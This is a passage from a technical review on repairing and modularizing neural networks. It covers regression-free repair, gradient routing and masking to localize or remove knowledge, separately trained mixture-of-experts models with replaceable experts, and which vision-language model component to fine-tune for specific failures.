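Some companies want a repair to break nothing. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt at Fujitsu to repair an image classifier this way. The classifier sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. The repair tool, NeuRecoverLite, looks for weights that strongly affect wrong answers but not right ones. It then searches for new values for those weights, using a score that rewards fixes and penalises breakages.

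The experiments tested 66 settings, with ten runs of each. For partly hidden cars, some settings kept overall accuracy from falling, but the repair still turned some right answers into wrong ones. For pictures showing the front or back of a car, some settings caused no new errors on the test images, though accuracy improved only slightly. When repairs were required to cause no new errors in either the training or test data, they typically fixed only one image or none.

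The results got worse when the search checked more images that the network already got right. The penalty depended on the share of these images that a repair broke, so with 1,000 images instead of 500, each breakage lowered the score by half as much, and the search accepted more breakages.

Nakagawa and colleagues adjusted the settings by hand to find repairs without breakages, so even the successful repairs may not do as well on new pictures. They conclude that developers can't guarantee a repair will cause no breakages on unseen data, but that preventing them on known cases is still worthwhile.

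## Can a network be built so that one part can be repaired alone?

The repairs described so far began with a finished network, so developers had to search for the part responsible. They could instead decide before training which part will do what. This makes a later repair easier only if the failure is inside one of the planned parts, and the design may reduce the network's performance.

### Why a function has no fixed place

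*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary training depends mainly on a network's inputs and outputs, not on what happens in between. Suppose the outputs of two modules are added and the correct total is 4. Contributions of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 10 and −6 all give the same loss, so training doesn't favour any of them. With 10 and −6, removing either module alone causes a bigger error than removing both.

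Training may still concentrate a function in one module, but not necessarily a predictable one. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) analyses a toy model with three attention heads and three features to learn. From small random initial weights, gradient descent concentrates each feature in one head, with each head equally likely. The three features therefore end up in three different heads only two times in nine. Otherwise, at least two features share a head, and repairing one feature could disturb another.

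### Routing each example to chosen weights

Gradient routing lets developers choose the location. One training step works as follows:

1. Developers label an example, for instance by topic, and the label selects a mask.
2. The example passes through the whole network as usual, which gives an output and a loss.
3. The training program calculates gradients backwards from the loss and multiplies them by the mask, which is 1 where the example may cause updates and 0 where it may not.
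4. The optimiser changes the weights using the masked gradients.

For a module's output $a$ and a mask value $m$, Cloud and colleagues do this by replacing $a$ with

$$m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

Here $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The sum equals $a$, so the network's output stays the same, but the gradient shrinks by a factor of $m$.

Suppose a network's output is $w_1 + w_2$, both weights start at 0, and the right output is 1. Ordinary gradient descent raises both weights to 0.5. With a mask of 1 for $w_1$ and 0 for $w_2$, it raises $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ at 0. Both networks produce the right output, but deleting $w_1$ removes the whole function only in the masked one.

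Cloud and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. Their network compressed each image into 32 numbers and rebuilt it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty that favoured small values. A separate decoder that received only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

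The results were less clear-cut in a language model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the network had evidently come to depend on them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and retrained it on two virology examples to test how easily it would relearn the topic. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, compared with 0.03 on web text.

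Routing can work even when developers label only some of the relevant examples. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues tried to confine everything about forests and trees to one region. When some of those stories had no label, routing the labelled ones and then deleting the region removed more of the model's ability on forest and tree stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training. The likely reason is an effect the researchers call absorption. In the two-weight example, once labelled examples have raised $w_1$ to 1, an unlabelled example produces no error, so $w_2$ stays at 0 even without a mask. Routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of routed data.

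They also trained a simple agent that could move to two kinds of square, with a separate expert for each. When labels showing which kind the agent had reached were available only 5% of the time, the expert for the desired kind did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

### How well can masking confine a function?

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) moves the mask from a module's output to its weight updates. Masking the output blocks gradients that earlier layers need, and it still lets some unwanted updates through to the second matrix of an MLP block. The paper's method, selective gradient masking, calculates every gradient normally and then sets the unwanted weight updates to zero. It also switches off the reserved region for some of the unrelated examples, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Boglioni and colleagues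 used similar masking to plant personal data in known weights.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to confine Spanish in a model with 64 million weights that they trained on English and Spanish stories. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. In one test, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total, so this text could update any weight. After they deleted the Spanish region, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio between the two numbers leakage:

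$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models.

Two languages are easier to separate than two sciences. In a second experiment, the researchers confined biology to one region of a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted that region, the model's loss on general subjects was about what an ordinary model would reach with 5% to 6% less computing. Recovering the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 after RMU, the untargeted removal method that Proud and Fram also tested. But the model did worse on medicine, chemistry and earth science than one trained without the articles labelled as biology, because the deleted region had absorbed some knowledge that those subjects share with biology.

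*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to five billion weights. The method adds a small module for each reserved subject beside the main MLP block in each layer. Text on that subject always updates its module and also updates the shared weights with a chosen probability. A higher probability improves the model's knowledge of the subject but leaves that knowledge less confined to the module.

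Each loss is given as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a model trained on children's stories with four reserved topics, the ratio was 0.94 on ordinary topics and averaged 0.95 on reserved topics with their modules on. With its module off, one reserved topic had a ratio of 0.61. In a larger model trained on real text, with only half the data labelled, the ratio for switched-off subjects was 0.60. Leaving the labelled text out of training instead gave 0.85, so much more of the unwanted knowledge remained.

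These experiments measure how cleanly developers can remove a function. None of them tests whether retraining the reserved region while freezing the rest corrects a fault, so they provide only indirect evidence for repair. In Roland and colleagues' design, retraining the biology module can't change the model's behaviour when that module is off, but when it is on, the model adds the module's output for every token, including tokens unrelated to biology.

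The closest result to a repair comes from reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) confined unwanted behaviour to one adapter, then deleted that adapter while keeping most of the improvement on the intended task.

Developers also have to choose the boundary before they know what will go wrong. A biology module is useful if the model later gets a fact about viruses wrong, but much less useful if the model fails biology questions because it can't do the arithmetic, since the shared weights handle arithmetic. Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no method that can separate heavily overlapping abilities. Developers may still be able to add a boundary later. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge in an existing model into removable experts, using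 masks on both the gradients and the choice of expert.

### Experts trained apart

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP block in each layer with several blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each token. If $r_i$ is the router's row of weights for expert $M_i$, the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i \, M_i(x), \qquad p = \text{softmax}(r_1 \cdot x, \; r_2 \cdot x, \; \ldots)$$

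Only the $k$ highest-scoring experts run. Developers normally train the experts and the router together, and Roland and colleagues note that this doesn't reliably give each subject its own expert.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained the experts separately, so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. They started from a public model with seven billion weights. To make a mathematics expert, they copied the model's MLP blocks and trained the copies on mathematics. The original blocks ran alongside the copies but stayed frozen, as did the attention layers. Every expert therefore learned to work with the same frozen weights.

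The router needs no joint training either. Each expert has its own row in the router, which starts as the average of vectors representing documents from that expert's data and then trains with the expert. Stacking the rows into one matrix joins the experts, and deleting a row removes its expert. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

With four experts, the joined model averaged 46.7 on 24 tests, or 47.8 after a little extra router training. A version trained without the frozen partner scored 38.8. Shi and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model in the normal way, on all the data at once. It scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing, and 51.5 with about twice as much, when it trained on as much data as the separate experts had. The best score from separate training was therefore nearly four points lower than the best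 from joint training.

### Replacing one expert

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tested replacing a single expert. They added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. They then replaced the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, while keeping the other experts fixed. The table compares the results with retraining one ordinary model on every subject, with and without "mid-training", an extra stage of training on large collections of text.

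| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Experts, old code expert | 46.7 | 56.6 | 33.4 | 45.9 | 94.3 | 36.8 |
| Experts, new code expert | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Retrained without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Retrained with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

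The new expert raised the code score by 16.5 points, and no other subject fell by more than 0.5 points. Replacing the mathematics expert in the same way raised the mathematics score by 13 points, and again no other subject fell by more than 0.5. This is some of the best evidence that developers can upgrade one part of a language model without retraining the others.

The result was still slightly worse than retraining everything with mid-training, mainly because of lower code and chat scores. The lead over retraining without mid-training is less informative, because the mathematics and code experts had already had mid-training. The chat score also fell ten points from the starting model, compared with less than six when the researchers retrained everything.

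The experts were less strictly separated than in FlexOlmo. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing all the shared layers no longer worked for this kind of training. Tool use, for example, relies on special tokens that the starting model had never learned. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when the layers that read and write tokens could also change. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made little progress unless the attention layers could change too. The researchers therefore let each expert adjust its own copy of the shared layers, then averaged the copies. Replacing an expert changes this average, so it can affect performance on every subject, although it barely did in these tests.

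The developer also has to retrain the router after each replacement. Retraining used only 5% of the instruction examples, but they had to come from every subject, so the developer still needs some data for the parts that aren't being repaired.

Upgrading one of four subjects requires training only one expert instead of repeating the training for all four, which is much less work. But each added expert makes the model bigger, and most of the experts need to run at once. The model has five experts, including the original model's own, and its overall score was 48.2 with four active but 36.8 with three. Improving the original model currently means retraining every expert built on it.

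Morrison and colleagues improved performance on whole subjects, but a specific failure may not belong to one subject. In Shi and colleagues' tests, training on mathematics raised the score on a varied set of reasoning problems from 35.6 to 45.4, so fixing a reasoning failure could require a better mathematics expert. Their router also used different combinations of experts in different layers and often included the public expert. When such a model gives a wrong answer about code, the cause could be the code expert, the public expert, the router or the shared attention layers.

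### When the parts have different jobs

Many models that answer questions about images are more obviously divided into parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small connector converts them into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the language model writes the answer. If the encoder produces the same vectors for two images that need different answers, training the later parts can't make them distinguish the images, just as B couldn't recover a deleted input in the small A, B, C network.

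Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked for the faulty component by training each one on the same failures. Their images included words that are visible from a distance but dissolve into scenery up close, distorted three-dimensional characters, and dotted patterns like those in colour-blindness tests. None of the 15 models they tested averaged more than 0.2% on a first attempt. They then fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with these results:

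| Part trained | Hidden words | Distorted characters | Dotted patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Connector | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Encoder | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Encoder and connector | 82.0% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Everything | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

Here the failure lies largely within one component, the encoder. Training the encoder alone worked about as well as training the whole network, and ten points better on the dotted patterns. But the repair data were too narrow for the improvement to carry over to tasks with a different visual style, and the researchers suspect that the encoder memorised patterns specific to these images.

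Gao and colleagues argue that the design is at fault because it passes an image through the encoder once, before any reasoning starts, and so discards spatial detail that the language model can't recover. They also argue that the connector destroys some of this detail. But training the encoder worked with the connector frozen, so the connector could evidently pass on the right answers once the encoder supplied them in a suitable form.

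Other visual failures come mostly from the language model, even though training it made no difference to the hidden words. *MindCube* (2025) tests whether models can work out the layout of a scene from a few views. Training only the encoder left accuracy at 37.8%, while training only the language model raised it to 51.4%. Training everything raised it to 52.7%, so the language model alone gave about 92% of the full gain.

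The kind of task doesn't reliably predict which component needs training. On the simple perception problems in *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), most of the improvement came from training the language model, even though perception might seem to depend on the encoder. Training the encoder as well helped further, but training the connector too didn't. Most of the multi-step tasks in *VisGym* (2026) benefited from training both the encoder and the language model.

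Even fine visual detail can depend on both the encoder and the language model. In *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025), training the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the model's average score by 1.31 points, and training the language model together with the encoder added another 1.34. Repairing the encoder alone also leaves the language model adapted to the old vectors, so the repair could make the overall results worse, just as the improved disparity model made car detection worse.

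Forgetting can also involve more than one module. *The Projector Forgets Too* (2026) examines models that get worse at earlier image tasks as they learn new ones. The researchers restored either the old connector or the old language-model adapter and left the other in its final state. They found that changes in both had contributed to the forgetting, although earlier methods had mostly tried to protect the language model.

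A whole component can also be too large a unit for a safe repair. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), researchers trained models on five new tasks in sequence and measured the effect on other abilities:

| Part trained | Change on new tasks (points) | Change on other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention matrices in the language model | +24.9 | −0.6 |
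| First matrices of its MLP blocks | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Training only the first matrices of the MLP blocks gave nearly all the benefit of training the whole language model and caused less than a tenth of the damage. These matrices are in every layer and have no separate function in the system's design, so the most useful part to train wasn't one of the three components its designers had kept separate.
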